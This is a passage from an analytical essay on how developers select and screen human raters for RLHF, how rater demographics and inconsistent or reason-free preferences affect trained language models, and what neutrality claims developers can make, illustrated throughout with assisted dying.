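Anthropic's researchers gave raters more freedom, mostly letting them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues recruited US-based workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. They identified the 20 or so who had produced about 80% of the data, and chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied the workers' conversations with the model were. They banned a few people for very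 low-quality data but did not filter anyone by agreement. When they checked later, raters and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Bai and colleagues hoped that a diverse dataset and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking, so Coyne classes their project as evidence. They also had a practical reason to distrust agreement scores, because when raters reviewed one another's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower scores. A filter based on agreement might therefore have removed the people most likely to bring up assisted dying.

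However, the raters had more guidance than the phrase "as they see fit" suggests. The researchers discussed difficult cases with a selected group of them on Slack. They also told raters in writing that the assistant should never condone "obviously bad or illegal behavior", should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, and should be especially humble about sensitive questions. A rater who followed this advice had some reason, whatever her own view, to mark down a response that favoured assisted dying, particularly where it is a crime.

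In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with 23 rules. The researchers wrote the rules after consulting earlier work on online harms and, for some rules, a lawyer. In one task, raters saw a rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and marked whether they had succeeded. In another, they picked the best of several responses. Coyne classes this as evidence too, because whether a response breaks a rule such as "Do not offer financial advice" seems to be a factual matter.

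That description fits how the raters applied the rules, but not how the rules came about. One rule forbade Sparrow to claim "preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs". A rater who believed that assisted dying is permissible might still have had to mark a response saying so as a violation. When Coyne discusses Constitutional AI, he treats a company's choice of principles as extension and their application as a separate matter. The same analysis fits Sparrow better than "evidence" alone does, because the researchers had settled whether Sparrow could express an opinion on assisted dying before anyone rated a response about it.

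Coyne's main example of authority comes from research on moderating online comments. *Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes software that predicts how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. A moderator chooses the characteristics of a jury's members, such as gender, race and political affiliation. The software then draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how toxic each would find the comment, and repeats this with 100 juries to get a stable result.

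The researchers tested the method with moderators of online communities and analysed the juries that 16 of them designed. The existing pool of raters was 74% White, and the new juries had 2.9 times that pool's share of non-White members. On average, switching to these juries changed 13.6% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The comments whose classification changed tended to be more divisive, with pairs of raters disagreeing about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

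The experiment shows that the choice of raters can change decisions, which the next section examines for language models. It is weaker as an example of raters having authority. The moderators chose the mix of jurors, so the juries were neither random nor representative. Several moderators said they favoured groups with relevant experience or knowledge, which is a reason to trust those groups' evidence. The jurors also did not vote on the new comments, because the software predicted their votes. It predicted individual jurors' ratings with 41% less error than a standard classifier, but accurately predicting a juror's vote doesn't give that juror any control over the result.

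Screening raters by agreement became common advice. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how researchers choose "super raters" who perform well, for instance by agreeing with the researchers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement among raters and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria. Both criteria suit extension and many factual questions, but a developer who applies them to every question will also filter out honest disagreement on topics such as assisted dying.

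Developers of current assistants may use raters differently from these early projects, but outsiders often cannot tell which role a developer had in mind. Coyne wrote in 2026 that the reasons for such choices in technical reports are often "partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated".

### Mixing the roles

Some roles can be combined. A court jury has authority partly because its members are ordinary citizens chosen at random and partly because juries are fairly good at finding the truth, so its verdict is also evidence. Extension can also include evidence if the developer's staff only want to follow public opinion, in which case they should select raters who represent or understand the public. But extension and authority conflict, because nobody can decide independently of a developer while trying to decide as it would.

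Coyne describes three ways projects go wrong by mixing roles. The first is *self-defeat*, where one part of the process undermines another. He gives Anthropic's Slack channel as a minor example, because the researchers asked for the raters' own judgment and then diluted it with theirs. He allows that this may have been necessary in practice.

*Fragmentation* happens when instructions are so vague that raters take on different roles without knowing it. Coyne's example is OpenAI's request that raters ensure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", words that could refer to company policy, public standards or a rater's own opinion. Ouyang and colleagues used that wording for the final evaluations rather than for training, and they defined each word, so the example is a little unfair to them. But the problem remains even with their definitions. They defined harmless outputs as ones that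 avoid physical, psychological or social harm, among other things, and raters can disagree about whether an assisted death is a harm. For borderline cases, they told raters to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which encourages each rater to rely on her own taste.

The most serious of the three is *misattribution*, where a developer publicly says its raters have one role but gives them another. Suppose the company in the screening example recruits a representative sample of 1,000 people, drops everyone who scores below 75, and announces that its representative panel overwhelmingly prefers surveys on assisted dying. Each panel member may have answered honestly, but the company chose the result when it set the test. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham. The company makes it look as if responsibility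 for the assistant's behaviour has partly passed to experts or the public, while keeping most of the control.

None of the four projects is a clear case of misattribution. Ouyang and colleagues openly said they were following their own preferences, and Bai and colleagues described their Slack guidance in the same paper in which they praised the wisdom of the crowd. Misattribution seems more likely when a company summarises such work for customers and leaves out the screening and the instructions.

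Coyne proposes dividing the rating work into separate questions and choosing a role for each. Lawyers could check what a response says about the law on assisted dying, staff could set its tone, and a sample of the public could decide whether the assistant should give a verdict. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each answer counts when they conflict. Coyne admits this and points out that any of the same three roles could make that decision. The company would have to choose which one, so the proposal would make its influence easier to see but wouldn't remove it.

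### Can a company's raters have authority?

Coyne argues that raters can have authority over a company even though it selects them, pays them and can stop sending them work. Organisations often create roles with power over themselves, as when a government sets up an independent agency to supervise it. A developer could choose the values at stake and the aggregation rule, then stay out of individual decisions.

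Coyne also answers two other objections. The first is that "authority" may sound too grand for people clicking on responses. He means only that raters' choices give the developer a somewhat binding reason to comply, whether or not the raters are right. The second is that anyone who judges whether a response is harmful seems to be supplying evidence. Coyne thinks that many such questions are hard and open-ended enough for the answer to count as a decision, and that a developer can instead ask raters which response they prefer.

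These replies show that raters could have authority, but the conditions are hard to meet. Independent agencies often have legal protection against interference, while most raters have nothing similar. A developer could publish its selection method, promise in advance to follow the result, and guarantee that nobody loses work for an unpopular choice. But its staff would still control the prompts and candidate responses.

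The number of raters matters too. If the public were evenly divided on assisted dying, a poll of 40 randomly chosen raters would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a poll of 1,000. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons, to save money, and Coyne accepts that a lone rater has no authority. Training combines many comparisons, so one rater rarely determines how a model behaves, but on an unusual question there may be few others to outweigh her.

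It is also unclear whom the sample should represent when people all over the world use the same assistant. A representative sample of Canadians might reasonably settle how an assistant discusses assisted dying in Canada, but it is much harder to see why their decision should bind users in Poland. The developer's consent doesn't justify binding those users, because the developer can only give up its own power to decide.

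Finally, people can reject the use of authority itself. Coyne thinks raters' judgments should not be used as evidence where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. He allows either extension or authority in such cases, and favours authority for political controversies because of their effect on the public. But many people who think assisted dying is murder believe there is an independent standard, and might prefer a wise adviser's judgment to a vote. Coyne can answer that reasonable disagreement about the standard is enough to justify a vote, but some parties to the dispute would reject that answer too.

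### What a developer may claim

A developer that uses raters for extension can claim that its assistant behaves as its staff intended. It can't cite the raters as independent support, because it chose them for agreeing with its staff, so any claim to neutrality has to rest on the staff's own aims and reasons. Ouyang and colleagues were careful to say they were not claiming that researchers, raters or customers were "the right source of preferences". Coyne points out that using raters this way has the advantage of keeping responsibility for the assistant clearly with the developer.

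If lawyers have checked what an assistant says about assisted dying in Oregon, the developer can cite their work as evidence that the assistant is accurate, but not as evidence that Oregon's law is a good one. Evidence about opinion supports claims about what people think, for example that 62% of a random sample of Canadian adults called a response balanced. The developer should name the population, the question and the date. The result would still only show how balanced Canadians found the response, and the developer would remain responsible for deciding to act on it.

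Authority would justify the much stronger claim that a fair sample of the public made the decision. With a fair voting rule, this could satisfy neutrality of procedure, at least among people who accept that a vote should settle the matter. The developer might still be to blame for the result. Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms could use juries to avoid taking a position on policy, and they insist that an organisation remains responsible for what its classifiers decide. None of the four projects from 2022 met the conditions for claiming that the public decided. A developer that wants to make this claim should publish how it drew the sample, how many raters it dropped and why, and how often it overrode the raters' decisions.

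## How much does the choice of raters change the model?

How a developer sampled its raters matters only if different raters would have produced a different model. Research so far suggests that social groups tend to rate the same responses differently, and that a model trained on one group's ratings behaves somewhat differently from a model trained on another's. But little of the disagreement between raters seems to come from the groups they belong to.

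### Whose survey answers do models match?

Some of the best-known early evidence comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. It compared the probability each model put on each answer with how 60 demographic groups had answered.

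Their score for the match on one question is

$$1 - \frac{D}{N-1}$$

where *N* is the number of answers and *D* is the least movement along the answer scale that would turn the model's distribution into the group's. Suppose 40% of a group answers "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not too much" and 10% "not at all", while the model always answers "a great deal". Matching the group means moving 30% of the probability one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, so *D* is 1 and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. To score a perfect 1, a model has to reproduce the group's internal disagreements as well as its most popular answer.

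The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model that had only learned to predict text, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

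The model with feedback training matched every group less well, but the drop was twice as large for very conservative people as for liberals. Some of the drop across all groups comes from overconfidence. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. No real group is that uniform, so the model scored poorly even with groups whose majority answer it gave.

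It's unclear whether the raters caused the shift. The groups that OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched best were liberal, well educated and well paid, roughly like the InstructGPT raters, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated responses for its commercial models. The two models in the table also had different starting points, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. AI21's j1-grande model offers a closer one. Its instruction-trained version scored 0.027 lower than the original with very conservative people and 0.002 higher with liberals, a much smaller shift in the same direction.

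The makeup of the raters does not explain the age results well. Almost none of the InstructGPT raters were over 65, and all nine models matched older people relatively poorly. But davinci, which had no raters, scored 0.770 with people over 65 and 0.795 with those under 30. The gap was smaller for text-davinci-003, which had learned from feedback and scored 0.698 and 0.700. Davinci's poor match with older people must have had another cause, presumably the text it learned from.

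### Do groups judge the same response differently?

To separate the raters' influence from other factors, researchers need to know who gave each rating. Two datasets made this easier. DICES (Aroyo et al., 2023) collects safety judgments of chatbot conversations and treats disagreement between raters as information, instead of following the common practice of averaging it away or taking a vote. PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) links feedback on language models to the people who gave it. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and included census-representative samples of the UK and the US, though all participants were English-speaking online workers.

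PRISM also asked participants to describe in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted expert sources, some wanted every side of a question, and some wanted facts that were unpopular or politically incorrect. Of the 15% who brought up whether an AI should seem human, 57% were in favour and 33% against.

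Many of these people wanted neutrality. About 18% objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, the most widely rejected trait in the study. But some were objecting to a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others to a "woke/liberal" one. A developer who removed the bias one group objected to could easily make the model seem more biased to the other.

Some requests varied by group. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for kindness and support, people with graduate degrees were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and people from Nordic countries were 19 points more likely to ask for customisation. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale ran these comparisons to generate hypotheses, not to test them. Participants wrote down whatever came to mind first, and two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately.

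*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different groups of people rate the same responses differently. In the study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rated five responses to prompts about gender. An uncensored model had written the responses, sometimes with instructions to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness.

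Men found the responses less toxic and less stereotyped than women did. Conservatives found them more sensitive and emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them higher on both than White participants did. People in their fifties found them less helpful than people under 31 did.

These differences are smaller than they sound. Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses "18% less toxic", but the figure comes from an *odds ratio* of 0.82, which compares men's and women's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating. If 52% of women agree that a response is toxic, their odds are 0.52/0.48, or about 1.08. Multiplying by 0.82 gives men odds of 0.89, so about 47% of them agree, not the 43% that "18% less" suggests. In this example, the five-point gap is still enough to turn a majority into a minority.

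### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then trained models on ratings from one group at a time, such as only women or only men, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven small models and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the responses. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. GPT-4o-mini also marked each response as emotionally aware or not. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave about five more emotionally aware responses per hundred than models trained on conservatives' (a difference of 0.049), as did models trained on White participants' ratings compared with Black participants' (0.046). All three differences were statistically significant.

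The choice of raters changed the models, but two of the results look backwards. Although Black and conservative participants had seen more emotional awareness in the original responses, the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. One possible reason is that stricter raters give a model more to correct. This fits all three comparisons, since women were also stricter than men about toxicity. Or GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models, may judge emotional awareness more as White and liberal raters do. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, but a panel of Black or conservative judges might not have. The experiment shows that different groups' ratings lead to different behaviour, but we can conclude that one group's ratings lead to better behaviour only if we assume that the scorer's standard is the right one.

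In one set of experiments, engineering decisions affected the models' toxicity scores more than the raters' gender did. For each factor, the table shows the difference in scores between two options.

| Choice | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's ratings | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale or two-point scale | 0.044 |
| Every rating or the majority's rating | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |
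| Every rating or only unanimous ratings | 0.203 |

(GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to one prompt and rewards those that score above the average. For that comparison, the team trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together.)

Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for the majority's rating, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as many labels, but this probably explains little of the difference. Training on the average rating, which leaves one label per response just as a majority vote does, lowered toxicity by 0.229. The amount of data is a stronger objection to the result for unanimous ratings, because raters were unanimous about only some 15% of responses, which left the model far less to learn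 from.

Ali and colleagues go further and say that inclusive methods make models safer. Their experiment supports only part of this. It measured toxicity, but a less toxic model doesn't necessarily serve the dissenting raters better, and nobody asked them whether they preferred the result.

Even a varied pool of raters is limited in the preferences it can express if the responses they choose from are too similar. In the study behind Meta's Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 21 leading models with 15,000 people in five countries. Ali and colleagues report that the models' outputs in this study covered a much narrower range of preferences than the people did.

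### How much do demographic categories explain?

The choice of raters changes the model less than the headline differences suggest. Ali and colleagues estimated 70 demographic effects, 14 for each of the five qualities, and seven were statistically significant. If no trait made any difference, about three or four would still be significant by chance, although some of the seven passed the threshold by a wide margin. Living in Germany instead of the US had no significant effect on any of the ratings.

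The regression also gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation a trait accounts for. It treats each rating as a continuous judgment that the answer scale cuts into categories, and the random part of that judgment has a variance of about 3.3. Being a man shifts the toxicity judgment by 0.197. Since about half the sample were men, this adds a variance of 0.197²/4, or about 0.01, so gender accounts for at most 0.3% of the variation. By the same method, the largest of the seven effects, the effect of being Black on sensitivity ratings, accounts for at most 0.7%. Similarly, if about half the PRISM participants were men, the 12-point gap in requests for kindness and support explains only about 2% of the variation in who made that request.

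Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For toxicity ratings, it was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.33 among conservatives and 0.39 among liberals. If group membership explained most of the disagreement, members of the same group would have largely agreed.

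Gender can explain only 0.3% of the variation in ratings and still change the model, because training combines thousands of ratings. Individual differences, such as one woman's dislike of swearing and another's tolerance of it, tend to cancel out, but a small shift that most women share does not. Demographic categories can therefore predict which way a large pool of raters will lean, even though they poorly predict what a particular rater will say.

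Demographics and politics predict some opinions much better than others. Democrats and Republicans disagree so widely about climate change that Santurkar and colleagues use the gap as a comparison to show how far most models' opinions are from those of the American public. But people also combine opinions in ways their party would not suggest. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (2023), which tests how well a language model can predict a person's survey answers, includes a Black Protestant Democrat who supported Black Lives Matter but did not describe themselves as a supporter of LGBT rights. Given only this person's demographics and politics, the model correctly predicted their answer on Black Lives Matter. When it was also given their answer on LGBT rights, it predicted incorrectly.

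A developer therefore can't assume that a few disabled raters will show what disabled people think about assisted dying. It needs to recruit enough of them to see how their views differ.

### Which population, and which traits?

Developers who use raters only to extend their own staff's judgment don't need a representative sample of any population. Other developers have to decide which population their raters should represent, and each obvious choice has a drawback.

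*Users* have a direct stake in the assistant, and the company can easily reach them. But people who dislike its answers tend to leave. If an assistant argued for assisted dying and devout users left because of it, the next sample of users would approve of its position more than the last, and the company might take this as proof that it had been right.

The *citizens* of a country are a natural choice where national law determines what doctors may do, but they have no clear right to decide for users abroad. A sample of *humanity* would let outsiders decide how an assistant discusses assisted dying in Canada, since only about five of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to the world's population would be Canadian.

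Finally, a developer could ask the people *most affected*. For assisted dying, that might mean terminally ill patients. Many disabled campaigners would add themselves, because they fear that legal assisted dying puts pressure on disabled people to die. Doctors and relatives have a claim too. People who see assisted dying as a private choice will probably want to include fewer groups than people who see it as a danger to others, so a developer that chooses which groups to ask has already partly taken a side.

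The developer must then choose which traits to balance. Ali and colleagues aimed for balance in gender, age, ethnicity, politics and country. Their categories allow 3 × 5 × 7 × 5 × 2 = 1,050 combinations, almost one for every person in the study, so no sample of that size could represent them all. They did not balance for religion, so a sample could match the census on all five traits and still contain far too few Catholics. Religion probably matters more than any of those traits for opinions on assisted dying.

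Recruitment also distorts the sample. Only 46 of the 1,095 participants, about 4%, were over 60. A developer could correct for this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. If a quarter of the population is over 60, each of the 46 would count as about six people. But a poll of 46 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and weighting doesn't reduce it. Weighting also assumes that older people who rate chatbot responses online think like older people who don't.

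### Counting people or counting groups

Suppose a population is 90% secular and 10% religious. When asked how an assistant should respond to questions about assisted dying, 60% of the secular group want it to summarize the different views, and the rest want it to decline. Only 20% of the religious group want the summary. A developer can recruit 1,000 raters either in proportion to the population or with 500 from each group.

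| Sample | Majority raters who prefer the survey | Minority raters who prefer the survey | Total for the survey | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 540 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 560 of 1,000 | Survey |
| Equal | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 400 of 1,000 | Decline |

Only the mix of raters differs between the two rows, but training would widen the resulting gap. If the model starts out equally likely to give either response, ideal training under the RLHF formulas with β = 0.25 produces an assistant that surveys views about 72% of the time with the proportional sample and about 17% with the equal one.

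Proportional sampling gives every person the same weight. Equal sampling gives the same weight to each group instead, so each member of the minority counts nine times as much as a member of the majority. This can be justified when a response describes the minority's own beliefs, because its members have more at stake and are more likely to notice mistakes. A small group that always has proportional weight may also lose every vote, even on questions the majority hardly cares about.

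But equal weight depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the minority consists of two churches with the same opinions and the developer counts them as separate groups, the share for the survey falls from 40% to about 33%. Splitting the majority into believers in progress and believers in tradition would raise it again. The developer could also give the minority between 10% and 50% of the total weight. In this example, the result flips once the minority's share passes 25%, and no fact about the population makes 10%, 25% or 50% the neutral figure.

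A proportional sample contains only 100 members of the minority, which leaves their opinion uncertain by about 8 percentage points. Pollsters often solve this part of the problem by interviewing extra members of a small group and then weighting their answers back down. With 500 people from each group, a developer would know the minority's opinion to within about 4 points and could still count it as 10% of the total, which would again give an overall figure of 56%. A developer can therefore recruit equal numbers without giving the groups equal weight.

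### Would a representative sample be neutral?

There is a good case that proportional sampling is a fair procedure. Raters are chosen without regard to their opinions, everyone in the population has the same chance of selection, and outsiders can check the result against a census. It also corrects distortions such as a pool with almost nobody over 65. People who lose under this rule can see that it wasn't designed to defeat them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale agree with Gabriel that alignment is a political problem and that people should choose its principles through a fair, democratic process. They point out that the dispute about how much an AI should refuse is ultimately moral, so better data cannot resolve it.

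The main objection to using a representative sample of raters is that it reproduces whatever norms prevail. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a model that perfectly matched public opinion might also copy the public's prejudices. In the 1950s, a representative sample of Americans would probably have preferred a response that condemned marriage between Black and White people. The objection is stronger where a government controls the press, because state-controlled media can already tilt a model through its pre-training text, and raters who have read the same newspapers for years could tilt it further in the same direction.

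Even a proportional sample of raters can produce an assistant that exaggerates the majority's lead. In the example above, 56% of raters preferred the survey, but the assistant gave it 72% of the time. Defenders of representative sampling can reply that they promised only a fair procedure, not a good result. That reply works only among people who accept a vote and agree on who should take part, and it doesn't help with neutrality of effect.

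A developer could also settle some matters regardless of what raters prefer, as many national constitutions protect basic rights from ordinary majorities. For example, it might reject any response that expresses contempt for a race, even if most raters like it. The developer could then no longer say that the public decided those matters. But it can still have neutrality of justification if people with different ideas of a good life accept its reasons, which is much more likely for a rule about racial contempt than for one about assisted dying.

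## Do preference datasets record what people value?

Even when developers choose raters fairly, it is still unclear what the ratings mean. A rater who prefers a response surveying views on assisted dying over a refusal may have thought about the subject for years, or she may have had no opinion until she saw the two responses. The preference data would be the same in both cases and would not include her reasons. The developer had also chosen in advance the question, the responses and the criterion she used to judge them, such as "better" or "harmless".

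### Answers without opinions

People often answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same policy questions months apart, many people's answers were almost uncorrelated. He called these answers *non-attitudes*. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference data may contain many of them. It also warns about *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. A settled preference would stay the same despite the change of wording and would last over time.

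One round of ratings can't distinguish between these. Here are three pools of 100 raters who would all be expected to split 73 to 27 between surveying and declining:

| Pool | Raters who would repeat their answer |
|---|---|
| 73 firmly prefer the survey and 27 firmly prefer declining | 100% |
| 46 firmly prefer the survey and 54 have no opinion and guess | 73% |
| All 100 are torn, and each picks the survey 73% of the time | 61% |

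The reward model would learn the same gap between the two scores from either pool, even though 27 people in the first pool object to the survey and nobody in the second does. The minority in the second pool had guessed, so a developer who wanted to protect them would not be protecting people who object.

Asking some questions twice would help, at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. Most widely used preference datasets contain no such repeats, so the team used two that allow at least some comparisons: PRISM, the dataset of feedback from 75 countries, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100.

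### What repeated ratings show

In PRISM, the team looked for cases where one rater had scored two nearly identical prompts at least 15 points apart. They report 136 such pairs out of 683, or about 20%. However, only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses as well as identical prompts. In most of the others the rater was scoring two different answers to one question, and giving different answers different scores is exactly what raters are supposed to do. (An appendix gives a rate of 55% at the same similarity threshold, from a much larger set of pairs, and the paper does not reconcile the two figures.)

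The firmest evidence comes from the 44 cases where the prompt, response and model were all the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, but 18 of those were greetings, thanks and other small talk, which matter little for a model's values. Only four cases involved ethics or politics. In one of them, a rater scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. People's answers to a survey on assisted dying could easily shift in the same way.

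Four cases are too few to show how often raters improvise their moral judgments. The team also examined only ratings that had changed, so the 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

The PluriHarms results are more useful for questions about harm. The team identified three pairs of prompts it considered equivalent in meaning. A rater's scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

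Such inconsistencies sometimes average out over many raters, but not always. Between two versions of a question about finding security flaws in software, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average moved only from 48.2 to 49.3. Between the two reactor prompts, 24% changed their score by that much, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. A larger or more representative pool would not remove a shift like this, since everyone sees the same wording. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between them.

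Screening raters by background wouldn't remove the problem either, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in how inconsistent raters were.

### Where the 18.6% figure comes from

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, but they don't show how they calculated this figure. Their appendix describes a simulation in which panels of five raters decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. The appendix doesn't give either count as a percentage. Seventeen prompts would be 18.6% of a set of about 91.

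Small panels are also unreliable. If 60% of all raters consider a prompt harmful, about 32% of random five-person panels will call it harmless by majority vote.

A more serious problem is how the team measured inconsistency. For each rater and topic, they calculated

$$\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the topic}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

and treated a high ratio as a sign of unstable preferences. Suppose one rater gives five prompts about assisted dying a score of 90 each, because she objects to the whole subject. Her variance is 0. Another rater gives 10 to a question about the law and 10 to one about hospice care, 50 to a request for a campaign speech, and 90 to each of two requests for a lethal dose. Her variance is 1,280. If random sets of her scores have an average variance of 1,000, her ratio is 1.28, and the filter would probably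 remove her if she rates other topics in the same way. Yet she might give exactly the same five scores every time. She only has a high ratio because she distinguishes between requests.

Raters with low ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than raters with high ratios, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are more permissive. Some of the gap may instead come from people who object to whole topics, since they would have both low ratios and high scores. A developer who applied this filter to remove noise could therefore give more weight to one side of a moral dispute. The team leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their evidence supports checking whether raters give stable answers, but the 18.6% figure is a poor estimate of how many harm labels are wrong.

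### A preference without its reasons

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preference data would leave out most of what raters value even if every rater had a settled preference. A preference only ranks one option above another. People usually construct their preferences from reasons that involve richer ideas, such as honesty, health or dignity. Without those reasons, a model has little basis for extending a preference to new cases in a way the person would accept.

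Two raters might both prefer a survey of views on assisted dying to a verdict, but for different reasons. One believes that adults should make up their own minds, and the other worries that a verdict in favour might influence someone who is depressed. If a user in Oregon, where assisted dying is legal, then asked how to apply, the first rater would probably want a full answer, while the second might want the assistant to ask how the user is feeling before explaining the procedure. The raters' recorded choices are identical, so the reward model cannot learn from them that the two would disagree about the Oregon request.

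Reducing preferences to a single score can also hide the difference between indifference and an unresolved conflict of values. A rater who thinks two responses are equally good will pick each about half the time. A rater who thinks one shows more respect for a patient's freedom and the other better protects vulnerable people, but can't say which matters more, might also pick each half the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives both raters a score gap of zero. But if a developer slightly improved the wording of one response, the first rater would now prefer it, while the second might still be unable to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the second rater's position a *preferential gap* and argue that no single score can represent it.

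One proposal models decisions in three stages. People judge the options by several separate values, weigh those values against each other where they can, and then choose. Preference data contain only the choice. Collecting people's reasons as well would give some information about the first two stages. However, some psychologists think people often come up with their reasons after choosing, so a dataset of reasons would need checking too.

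*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 79% neither defined nor described "values". Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% did not specify whose values they referred to.

These percentages describe research from 2016 to 2024 that the team found through citations of four influential papers, including the ones on InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant. Those papers helped establish training on human preferences, so it isn't surprising that most of the work citing them also relies on preferences. Two members of the team read each paper. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, but Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does, was only 0.22. Kappa was 0.47 on whether a paper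 relied on preferences or principles, so the 82% figure is approximate, though a somewhat lower one would still be a large majority.

### The case for preferences

Using preferences as a stand-in for values can be reasonable because choices are observable. An auditor with the data can check a claim that 73% of raters picked the survey, but would find it much harder to check a claim that the survey reflects their deepest values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind this approach, which treats people as trying to satisfy their preferences, has been extremely successful as a foundation for economics.

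Relying on preferences also offers some protection against paternalism. A developer that overrides people's choices in the name of what they "really" value claims to understand them better than they understand themselves. Suppose most raters prefer an answer that surveys the debate on assisted dying, while a panel of bioethicists thinks the assistant should decline to answer. The developer can follow the raters without claiming that their idea of a good life is better than the panel's, which helps it meet neutrality of justification.

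The argument from paternalism is strongest when people are choosing for themselves. If a patient asks for a frank verdict and gets one, the assistant has respected her wishes. But raters usually judge responses to other people's questions, and training imposes their preferences on users who never agreed to them. A developer that follows raters instead of bioethicists may just be replacing one group's opinion about what is good for patients with another's. This objection is weaker when users rate answers to their own questions, though even they may rate what comforts them now above what helps them later.

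Preference data are also ambiguous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that "preferring" a response can mean liking it, being disposed to choose it, or judging it better all things considered. A rater could enjoy reading a passionate verdict on assisted dying and still think that no assistant should give one. Preferences are useful evidence about values, but the developer needs to know which kind of preference it asked for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train assistants to follow norms suited to their social role instead of preferences, which would require some agreement about what those norms are.

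### Vague words and limited options

The developer's choice of words affects the data too. The political theorist Ernesto Laclau used the term *empty signifier* for a word that different groups can rally behind because it has no fixed meaning. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to "alignment", which almost everyone can support until someone has to say what it means in practice. The word "harmless" in a rater's instructions causes a similar problem.

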